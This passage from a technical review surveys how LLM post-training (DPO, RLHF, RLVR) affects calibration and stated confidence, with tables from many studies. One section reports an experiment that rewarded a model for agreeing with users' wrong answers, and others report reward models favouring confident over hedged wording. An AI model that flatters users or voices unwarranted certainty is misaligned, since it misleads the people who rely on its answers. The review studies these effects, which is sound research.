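Luo and colleagues provide the clearest figures for individual training stages. They tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the nonprofit research institute Ai2 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The table also gives results after their correction, which chooses a temperature by comparing the model with a base model.

| Training completed | ECE | ECE after correction | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
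|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO raised ECE by about 10 percentage points, far more than the uncertainty of about 1 point in each figure. RLVR made almost no difference. The table has no base model, but Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.5% for the closely related Llama-3-8B base model on the same test. If Llama-3.1-8B started from a similar level, instruction tuning added about 5 points, half as much as DPO.

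The corrected Brier scores are nearly identical, so the DPO model's rescaled confidence predicted which of its answers were right about as well as the instruction-tuned model's did. DPO therefore seems to have mostly changed the scale of the probabilities, as Anthropic's single temperature of 2.5 had suggested for RLHF.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports strong overconfidence in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a mixture of MMLU, MedMCQA and elementary science questions, their ECEs ranged from 14.2% to 20.1%. Ai2's Tulu version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 62.3% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 19.5%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 82%.

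Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but they deliberately chose poorly calibrated models. They left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was decently calibrated in their tests. They also describe one of the four, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model, although their appendix mentions only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. That is instruction tuning, so Vicuna's ECE of 14.2% is better evidence that instruction tuning harms calibration than that RLHF does.

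### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred response much more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses, a model that matched them would give the preferred one 70% of the pair's combined probability, but a collapsed model gives it nearly all.

The DPO loss shows how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the first response relative to the second. If 70% of people prefer the first, the expected loss is

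$$-0.7\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) - 0.3\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is log loss, a proper score, and it is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ = 0.7. But $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is not the model's probability of giving the first response. At the common setting of $\beta$ = 0.1, this minimum requires a $\Delta$ of about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 4,800. If the two responses started out equally likely, the first gets 99.98% of their combined probability. Minimizing the DPO loss can therefore make $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ perfectly calibrated to people's preferences while making the model's own probabilities extreme.

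Collapse can go further if the data contain only one judgment for each pair. The loss then keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so no finite value minimizes it. In practice, developers stop training long before collapse is complete.

Like the sharpening formula for RLHF, this explains extreme preferences between responses but not overconfidence about the answer letters in a multiple-choice exam. Xiao and colleagues argue that collapse spreads to new pairs of responses and then to answer options. Their evidence, that the models are very confident in many wrong answers, fits this explanation but would also fit others.

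### A reward for agreeing with the user

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether deliberately rewarding sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, would damage calibration. Sahoo used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions, each with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The model earned 1 point for agreeing and 0.2 for a neutral reply, and lost 1 for contradicting the user. It could also earn up to 0.5 for using words such as "definitely".

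On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 9.7% before this training and 10.3% after it. A control model that Sahoo fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions had an ECE of 9.9%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 for the comparison with the starting model), so Sahoo did not find the collapse described in the paper's title. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a 0.6-point difference would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

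The training may have been too weak to affect calibration. Before it began, Sahoo tried three of the prompts, and the model corrected the user in two. The training ran for only 750 steps and used LoRA with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Sahoo calls the starting point a base model but also attributes the model's resistance to sycophancy to instruction tuning, so it may have lost some calibration before the experiment. The result shows only that this amount of sycophancy training had no detectable effect on calibration on exam questions.

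### Llama 2 before and after chat training

A rise in ECE doesn't show whether a model has become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues measured that ability in chat models but not in their base models. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The researchers asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and sampled 12 answers to each question. They treated answers that varied widely in meaning as a sign of uncertainty.

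| AUROC | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one wording | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| TriviaQA, six wordings | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions, one wording | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Natural Questions, six wordings | 77.9% | 73.1% |

The figures that Cox and colleagues call calibration are AUROC scores, which measure only how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. The chat model scored 8 to 10 points lower than the base model. Sampling the 12 answers across six paraphrases of the question, instead of from one wording, recovered about half the loss, while the base model's score hardly changed. The chat model's answers therefore depended more on the exact wording. Cox and colleagues suggest that post-training made it overfit to particular phrasings.

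Sampling may exaggerate the loss of calibration. If a chat model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, 12 samples will usually all give that answer, whether its probability is 99% or 99.99%. The probabilities could still help distinguish answers that are more likely to be correct, even when the samples are identical.

These results are compatible with the corrected Brier scores for Ai2's models. Luo and colleagues first measured their models after instruction tuning, so their comparison would miss any information a model lost before then. The tasks also differ, since one involves choosing a letter and the other writing an answer.

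### Why the results differ

The results probably differ partly because the training differed in strength. The RLHF run on LLaMA-7B and Sahoo's sycophancy training both used LoRA, which may be why neither changed ECE much. The LLaMA-7B study also used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than DPO. None of these studies applied full-strength RLHF and DPO to the same base model with the same data, so they don't show whether DPO is inherently worse for calibration.

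Training with log loss could worsen or improve calibration, depending on the data. Instruction tuning on Alpaca with this loss made LLaMA-7B more overconfident, but Xiao and colleagues later corrected overconfident models by using it to train them on the correct answers to exam questions. Log loss rewards calibrated probabilities for whatever the data contain. A model trained on exam questions therefore learns directly how often each answer is right, whereas training on Alpaca teaches it which reply to write.

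Calibration may also depend on model size. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* also tested the Pythia base models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All scored only slightly above chance on MMLU, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident in their guesses. Luo and colleagues found that ECE on MedMCQA also fell with size among post-trained models. But large models can still be poorly calibrated. GPT-4o, OpenAI's large commercial model, had an ECE of 21.2% on MedMCQA, close to the 25.1% of Ai2's 8-billion-parameter model after DPO.

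Question format affects the measurements even for the same model. When Luo and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over different orders of the answer options, the DPO model's ECE fell from 25.1% to 15.6%, so some of its confidence had evidently depended on the order. The LLaMA-7B study placed five solved questions before each MMLU question, whereas Xiao and colleagues simply asked for a single letter. Such examples had improved the calibration of Anthropic's base models, so they may explain some of the difference between these studies.

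### Repair by further training

To repair calibration, Xiao and colleagues briefly trained models on 3,000 exam questions and their correct answer letters. They compared this method with temperature scaling, testing both on 2,000 questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used for training. Each cell gives ECE on the three datasets, then on ARC-Challenge.

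| Model | No repair | Temperature scaling | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | 19.5% / 12.1% | 11.3% / 6.8% | 2.4% / 6.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% / 8.5% | 6.0% / 2.2% | 3.8% / 3.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% / 13.3% | 6.7% / 11.6% | 5.4% / 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% / 13.2% | 8.0% / 9.9% | 6.5% / 4.2% |

Further training gave the lowest ECE for all four models on the familiar datasets and for two on ARC-Challenge. It also slightly improved accuracy. When GPT-4 compared the models' chat responses before and after the repair, it chose the repaired version for two models and the original for the other two, so the repair did not consistently make responses worse.

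Further training's advantage on the familiar datasets depends on the measure, however. The figures in the table cover only the top answer. Xiao and colleagues also calculated a class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities for A, B, C and D separately. By that measure, temperature scaling did better than further training for all four models on the familiar datasets. For Tulu, the class-wise ECE was 3.4% with temperature scaling and 5.8% with further training.

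To explain when a repair costs accuracy, Xiao and colleagues divide models into two regimes. They define a target accuracy $a^*$ as the highest that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model whose accuracy $a$ is below $a^*$ is "calibratable", meaning that it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. One with an accuracy above $a^*$ is "non-calibratable" and must have some calibration error. They also prove that, for any accuracy, some model exists with

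$$\text{class-wise ECE} \le 2\,|a - a^*|.$$

Xiao and colleagues place the preference-trained models in the calibratable regime because the repair improved their calibration without reducing their accuracy. They then trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers. Tulu's accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 62.3% to 83.4%, but its ECE was 9.0% even though the training penalized miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues interpret this result as a move into the non-calibratable regime.

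High accuracy does not by itself prevent calibration. A model that is right 83.4% of the time can reach an ECE of zero by giving every top answer 83.4% confidence. Any limit on calibration must therefore come from the particular network and training method. Xiao and colleagues leave the value of $a^*$ open.

Their own comparisons also give little support for the penalty. Tulu trained without it had 89.6% accuracy and 8.8% ECE, both slightly better than with it. For OLMo 2 and Mistral, the penalty also barely changed ECE, and it lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. It reduced ECE substantially only for Vicuna, from 12.2% to 4.7%, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 60.2%.

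### How far temperature can go

Temperature scaling takes less compute than further training, but a temperature that suits one kind of text may not suit another. Xie and colleagues fitted a single temperature on general instructions and replies, then tested it on exam and trivia questions. They compared it with their adaptive method, fitted on the same data, which predicts a temperature for each token.

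| ECE | No correction | One temperature | Adaptive temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 29.8% | 27.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, MMLU | 22.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 7B Chat, MMLU | 14.1% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 22.1% | 18.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 27.2% | 26.9% | 25.4% |

The single temperature barely improved Llama 2 7B's calibration. Xie and colleagues point out that only a small share of the tokens in ordinary replies carry a fact or an answer, so a temperature that suits the average token may leave the model overconfident on those that do. Their adaptive method did much better in most cases, but it hardly improved Qwen's calibration on TriviaQA.

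Part of the improvement came from the loss used to fit the temperatures. When the model's top token was wrong, this loss pushed its probabilities towards an even spread over all tokens. With two more conventional losses, the adaptive method's ECE for Llama 2 7B on MMLU was 22.6% and 14.9% instead of 12.5%.

Luo and colleagues had more success with single temperatures because they fitted one for each MMLU subject. Their method adjusts the temperature so that the model's confidence matches a base model's on questions where the two agree. For Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced average ECE from 23.68% to 8.60%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which needs the correct answers, did slightly worse at 9.75%, probably because each subject had few labelled questions for fitting.

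The remaining 8.60% may overstate the model's miscalibration. It is the average of ECEs computed separately for 57 MMLU subjects, and many of these subjects have so few test questions (100 to 200) that chance can noticeably inflate their ECEs.

The method can also use a base model from another developer. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used the Gemma-3-12B base model as the reference. On MedMCQA, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. With Llama-3-8B, a less well-calibrated reference, it fell to 8.0%.

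An answer is more likely to be right when two models agree on it, which creates a problem for this method. Suppose a base model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. A stronger model gives the same answer on 55 of those 60 questions and on 15 of the other 40. The base model's confidence on the 70 shared answers is 60%, but 55 of them, or 79%, are right. Matching the stronger model's confidence to 60% would make it underconfident on these questions. The method therefore works best when the two models are similar in accuracy, although the GPT-4o result suggests that it can still help when they are not.

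## Chat models asked to state their confidence

Chatbot users see a model's words, not its output probabilities. Post-training can make those probabilities overconfident, but the model might still state a reasonable level of confidence when asked. The first broad test, in 2023, suggested that models often do. Later tests are less encouraging, and several suggest that preference training contributes to overconfidence in the model's words too.

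### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer matched the official one.

Many commercial models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as an estimate of the model's probability. For stated confidence, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. In another version, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and used the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE.

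| Model and source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ten samples | 14.0% | 25.6% | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 6.8% | 23.4% | 38.9% |
| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 5.4% | 6.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4, ten samples | 7.8% | 21.9% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 2.4% | 20.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 4.1% | 5.6% | 19.8% |

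Stated confidence had the lower ECE in every case, but with one guess the difference on SciQ was only about 2 points. Asking for four guesses helped far more on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where researchers have found that people are less overconfident if they first consider other answers.

Asking for a stated confidence did not improve calibration for every model. When Claude 1 was asked for one guess per question on SciQ, its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.5%, compared with 21.6% for confidence estimated by sampling.

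Results are more mixed on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for which lower is better. After temperature scaling of both measures, GPT-4's sampling-based confidence scored slightly better than its stated confidence on TriviaQA (0.077 against 0.084). On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was still clearly better (0.227 against 0.362). The advantage of stated confidence on TriviaQA therefore came mostly from a better overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling can also provide.

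Ten samples also give only a coarse measure of confidence. A model that gives its most common answer 97% of the time will usually repeat it in all ten replies and appear 100% confident. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with ChatGPT and saw no meaningful improvement. They did not ask base models to state their confidence, so their results can't show whether asking recovers the calibration a model had before post-training.

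### How the prompt affects the comparison

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) reused the one-guess prompt on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. This time stated confidence did worse than the token probabilities, with an average ECE of 43.3% compared with about 31%.

However, the token probabilities depended heavily on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang measured the same answers, the average probability was 14.9% after a bare question and 73.2% after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The average ECE could still be about 31% in both cases because the models were mostly underconfident in the first and always overconfident in the second. Changing the prompt reversed which measure had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

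The prompt also changed how well the token probabilities ranked the answers. Their AUROC was 56.8% after the bare question and 75.7% after the full prompt, compared with 70.2% for stated confidence. Token probabilities may therefore be better than stated confidence for ranking answers, when they are available and come from the prompt that produced the answer.

These models are much smaller than GPT-4, and Kim and Kang averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of counting repeated answers. Their result doesn't refute the 2023 result, but it shows how much such a comparison depends on the method.

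Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. On logic problems from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and was right 36% of the time. On the science questions in SciQ, it stated 92% and was right 97% of the time. Stated confidence varies less than accuracy, so the same model can look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and also find it in people.

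### Stated confidence before and after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers showed each model every option of an MMLU question in turn and asked for its confidence as a percentage. The average ECE was 39% for the base models and 61% for the chat models, and ECE was higher after post-training in all six.

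These figures are high partly because three of every four options were wrong and the models stated high confidence in many of them. The answer letters' probabilities also covered all four options, but their average ECE rose only from 6% before post-training to 22% after it. In this test, stated confidence was worse calibrated than those probabilities at both stages.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to indicate their certainty while answering MMLU questions. The base models used more hedges, such as "I'm not sure", than emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain", while the RLHF versions did the opposite.

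### Why a reward model may penalize hedging

RLHF could produce this change if the reward model gives lower scores to hedged answers. Training would then make hedges rarer, even where they are warranted.

Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways to begin an answer. Plain statements received an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. More confident wording therefore didn't always score higher, and the gap between plain and emphatic answers was larger than the gap between emphatic and hedged ones.

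If differences between this model's scores are log-odds of human preference, as in Anthropic's method, the gap of 3.21 between plain and emphatic answers implies odds of about 25 to 1, and the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers implies odds of about 360 to 1.

The human judgments used to train the reward model were much less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues searched its four training datasets and found hedges in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% and 2.72% of the same two groups, respectively. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Hedged responses may have been worse in other ways, so these counts don't prove that raters disliked the hedges themselves.

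A preference for plain answers can still mislead users, because a model that stops hedging sounds sure even if it never claims to be. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the beginning of an answer. Participants chose to rely on plain statements about 90% of the time, nearly as often as on emphatic ones. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the one then leading a major reward-model leaderboard. All five scored direct wrong answers higher than wrong answers that began with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to the correct answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

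### Reward models that favour high numbers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with numbers in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark, where one response in each pair is known to be better. They made two copies of the same response and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. A good judge should prefer the copy with the high score when the response is good and the copy with the low score when it is bad.

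ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3, preferred a high confidence score to a low one for 97% of the better responses and 87% of the worse ones. It picked the worse response in 8% of pairs without scores, but in 59% when Leng and colleagues gave the worse response a high score and the better one a low score. The bias was weaker in a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, which preferred the high score about 60% of the time for both better and worse responses.

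Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to RLHF with PPO. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further, with the loss

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(\text{better, high}) - R(\text{better, low})\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(R(\text{worse, low}) - R(\text{worse, high})\bigr).$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a response with a high or low confidence score attached, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The loss falls when a high score raises the reward of the better response and lowers the reward of the worse one. This training reduced one reward model's preference for high scores on worse responses from 94% to 38%.

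The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from a response, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer with a reward of 2 ends up with 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. For an answer with a reward of 0, the results are −0.8 and 0.8.

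This rule discourages confidence in poor answers, but it is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in $s$, so stating either 0 or 1 always maximizes the expected reward. A model that expects its answer to be slightly better than average would get the most reward by claiming certainty. Both methods also rely on the reward model's scores, and an answer that scores well may not be correct.

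Leng and colleagues tried both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with six sets of questions, asking for an answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. These are averages over all 12 tests:

| Training | Llama3-8B ECE | Llama3-8B accuracy | Mistral-7B ECE | Mistral-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 38.7% | 54.9% | 36.9% | 58.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 35.5% | 59.2% | 36.9% | 59.5% |
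| PPO with requests for confidence | 40.3% | 58.8% | 37.3% | 59.6% |
| PPO-M | 31.5% | 60.2% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 27.1% | 59.7% | 32.4% | 59.7% |

Ordinary PPO did not raise the average ECE of either model. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in 9 of the 12 tests, although the paper describes a loss of calibration. Accuracy improved, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when stated confidence is already near its maximum. Ordinary PPO training also did not include requests for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias toward high stated confidence could have little direct effect.

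The third row is a better test of that bias. Training used the ordinary reward model, but some of the prompts asked for confidence, and Llama3-8B's ECE rose to 40.3%. PPO-M used the same prompts with the corrected reward model and reached 31.5%. Mistral-7B showed a similar difference between the two methods, but its ECE barely rose when these prompts were used with the ordinary reward model.

Both repairs kept accuracy about the same as ordinary PPO did, but they mostly lowered the models' confidence without making it more informative. Llama3-8B's average AUROC was about 56%, not far above chance, with ordinary PPO and with both repairs. Mistral-7B's rose by only one or two points.

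A version of PPO-M for DPO did better on this measure. It raised Mistral-7B's average AUROC from 56% to 63% and cut its ECE from 36.2% to 22.4%. Some of the drop in ECE came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same responses reduced ECE to 28.3%.

### More confidence in its own answer

When a chatbot is asked how sure it is, it usually has to judge an answer it has just given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this affects its confidence. Chat software marks which messages come from the user and which from the model, so the researchers could present the same answer as coming from either. They did this for every option of the MMLU questions, with the six open models and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

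They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher each measure was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
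|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Choice of words | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3. It also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, because a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer.

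The researchers inserted these answers into the model's message themselves, including wrong options that the model might never have chosen. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other. The experiment therefore shows the effect of labelling an answer as the model's own, which may differ from the effect of the model having worked it out.

Kim and Kang had models rate real answers without telling them who had written each one. When a model had got a question wrong, its confidence was 4.4 points higher in its own wrong answer than in another model's. So the preference may come partly from the answer still being plausible to the model, rather than from the label.

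Software might use this effect as a simple fix by presenting a model's answer in a new prompt as the user's and asking for confidence again. In the experiment, this brought the chat models' calibration close to that of the base models. But the base models' stated percentages were also badly calibrated, so the fix leaves a large error in those.

### When asking repairs the loss

Asking a model for its confidence helps only if the model still has information about its own reliability and uses it in the reply. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found evidence that some models have this information but don't express it when simply asked. Their stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale. The researchers estimated each answer's accuracy from the model's internal activity, then altered that activity to make the stated confidence match the estimate,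 which substantially reduced calibration error.

Small models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state a confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Rescaling can lower these numbers to match average accuracy, but readers still can't use them to tell which answers to check.

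Among the strongest models of 2026, calibration depends on both the developer and the task, so good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

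Some chat models are overconfident on hard questions, but others are not. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time and stated 43%. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise found an earlier Claude Opus underconfident and a small Gemini model severely overconfident. Differences in post-training could explain this, but neither study compared the models' training.

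A model's stated confidence can be useful even if it is badly scaled, as long as it is higher for right answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. Its estimates had an AUROC of 71%, so they gave some guidance on which problems to try first. A user would have to check such estimates against results on similar problems before reading them as probabilities.

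## Reasoning models rewarded only for correct answers

Raters and reward models that favour confident answers may explain some of the overconfidence that follows preference training. RLVR uses neither, because a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones. Developers use RLVR to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models are overconfident too, although their ECE often falls during training because they become more accurate.

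### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

Consider again a model with three possible answers that have a 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 chance of being right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the model averages 0.46 when it samples answers in those proportions and 0.60 when it always gives the first answer.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers whose expected reward is above the model's current average. At the start, the first answer's expected reward is 0.14 above average. When its probability has reached 0.9 and the other two are at 0.08 and 0.02, the average is 0.566, and the first answer is still 0.034 above it. This advantage disappears only when the first answer's probability reaches 1, at which point the model is 100% confident in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

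In this example, training raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 46% to 60%, but it raises the average probability the model assigns to them from 46% to 100%. The result resembles the sharpening that Anthropic saw after RLHF. The model also gains nothing by admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Many benchmarks score it this way too.

A real question in mathematics has a fixed answer, so the 0.6 applies to a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. A model that learns the answer to every training question can be certain and right on all of them. Its overconfidence then appears on new questions, as it did for image classifiers that memorized their training photographs.

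Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep any probability on answers it has learned are wrong. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim to prove more than this, that every solution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is too strong, since a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much. They also argue that such extreme confidence will carry over to similar questions, including some that the model gets wrong.

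### What happened to confidence during RLVR

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in two separate experiments, one on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the other on mathematics problems. They then asked each trained model for its confidence on the same kind of question and on several other tests. The table also includes their method, RLCR, which penalizes miscalibration.

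| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, HotpotQA comparison | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |
| Base model, mathematics comparison | 56.1% | 39% | 47.8% | 45% |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% | 26% | 52.5% | 49% |
| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 10% | 50.9% | 25% |

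RLVR lowered ECE on the kind of question used in training, because accuracy rose by 17 to 23 percentage points. On tests of tasks the model had not been trained on, accuracy rose much less and ECE went up.

After RLVR on HotpotQA, accuracy and ECE added up to 100%, which means the model stated almost complete confidence in nearly every answer. Its AUROC was 50%, so its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model was not asked for its confidence during RLVR, so the reward could affect its stated confidence only indirectly.

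The probabilities of the answer's tokens were also close to 100%, with an ECE of 36%. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the words are nearly certain by the time it writes the answer. Small differences between these probabilities still helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers on HotpotQA (AUROC 72%), but not on mathematics (52%).

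Ma and colleagues studied RLVR on harder mathematics. They tested several language models on problems from the 2023 and 2024 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and all had an ECE above 30%. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

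| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO, token probabilities | 49.0% | 31.1% | 79.6% |
| After GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 24.8% | 74.9% |
| Before GRPO, stated confidence | 46.4% | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| After GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 37.2% | 53.2% |

ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence, although the paper describes a degradation of calibration. The paper bases this claim on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 31.2% to 36.2% for token probabilities but fell from 42.6% to 36.3% for stated confidence. By the paper's formula, positive calibration error cannot exceed ECE, yet the reported 36.2% exceeds the ECE of 24.8%, so the published figures must use some other weighting.

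The paper also reports that average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, rose from about 88% to above 98%. With the model's accuracy at 42.5%, this would imply an ECE of at least 55%, but the paper reports 37%. The two results probably use different measures of confidence. The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, because it means confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

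Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, so an earlier stage may have caused much of its initial overconfidence. Similarly, DPO had raised the ECE of Ai2's Llama model to about 25% before RLVR, which may explain why RLVR barely changed it.

### Supervised training compared with GRPO and DPO

*Know When You're Wrong* explains why supervised training should preserve calibration better than reinforcement learning. Supervised training minimizes log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

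PPO and GRPO weight each update by the response's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the expected reward. Repeated updates can push the probability of an answer with only a slight advantage close to 1. DPO fits people's choices between responses, which can lead to preference collapse.

To test this, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each method for 1,600 more steps, using the same data from seven tasks. The model had already been through reinforcement learning.

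| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 80.6% | 16.3% |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 87.9% | 3.4% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 80.9% | 13.5% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 78.5% | 11.7% |

Only supervised training repaired the model's calibration. But GRPO and DPO did not make ECE worse, so the experiment doesn't directly show that they damage calibration. GRPO improved ECE slightly, by about as much as it improved accuracy. A fairer test of the theory would start from a model that had never been trained with reinforcement learning.

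The supervised data included examples of judging answers, which train calibration more directly than ordinary supervised data does. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers used the model's own correct solutions. When they used the published solutions to a set of school mathematics problems instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

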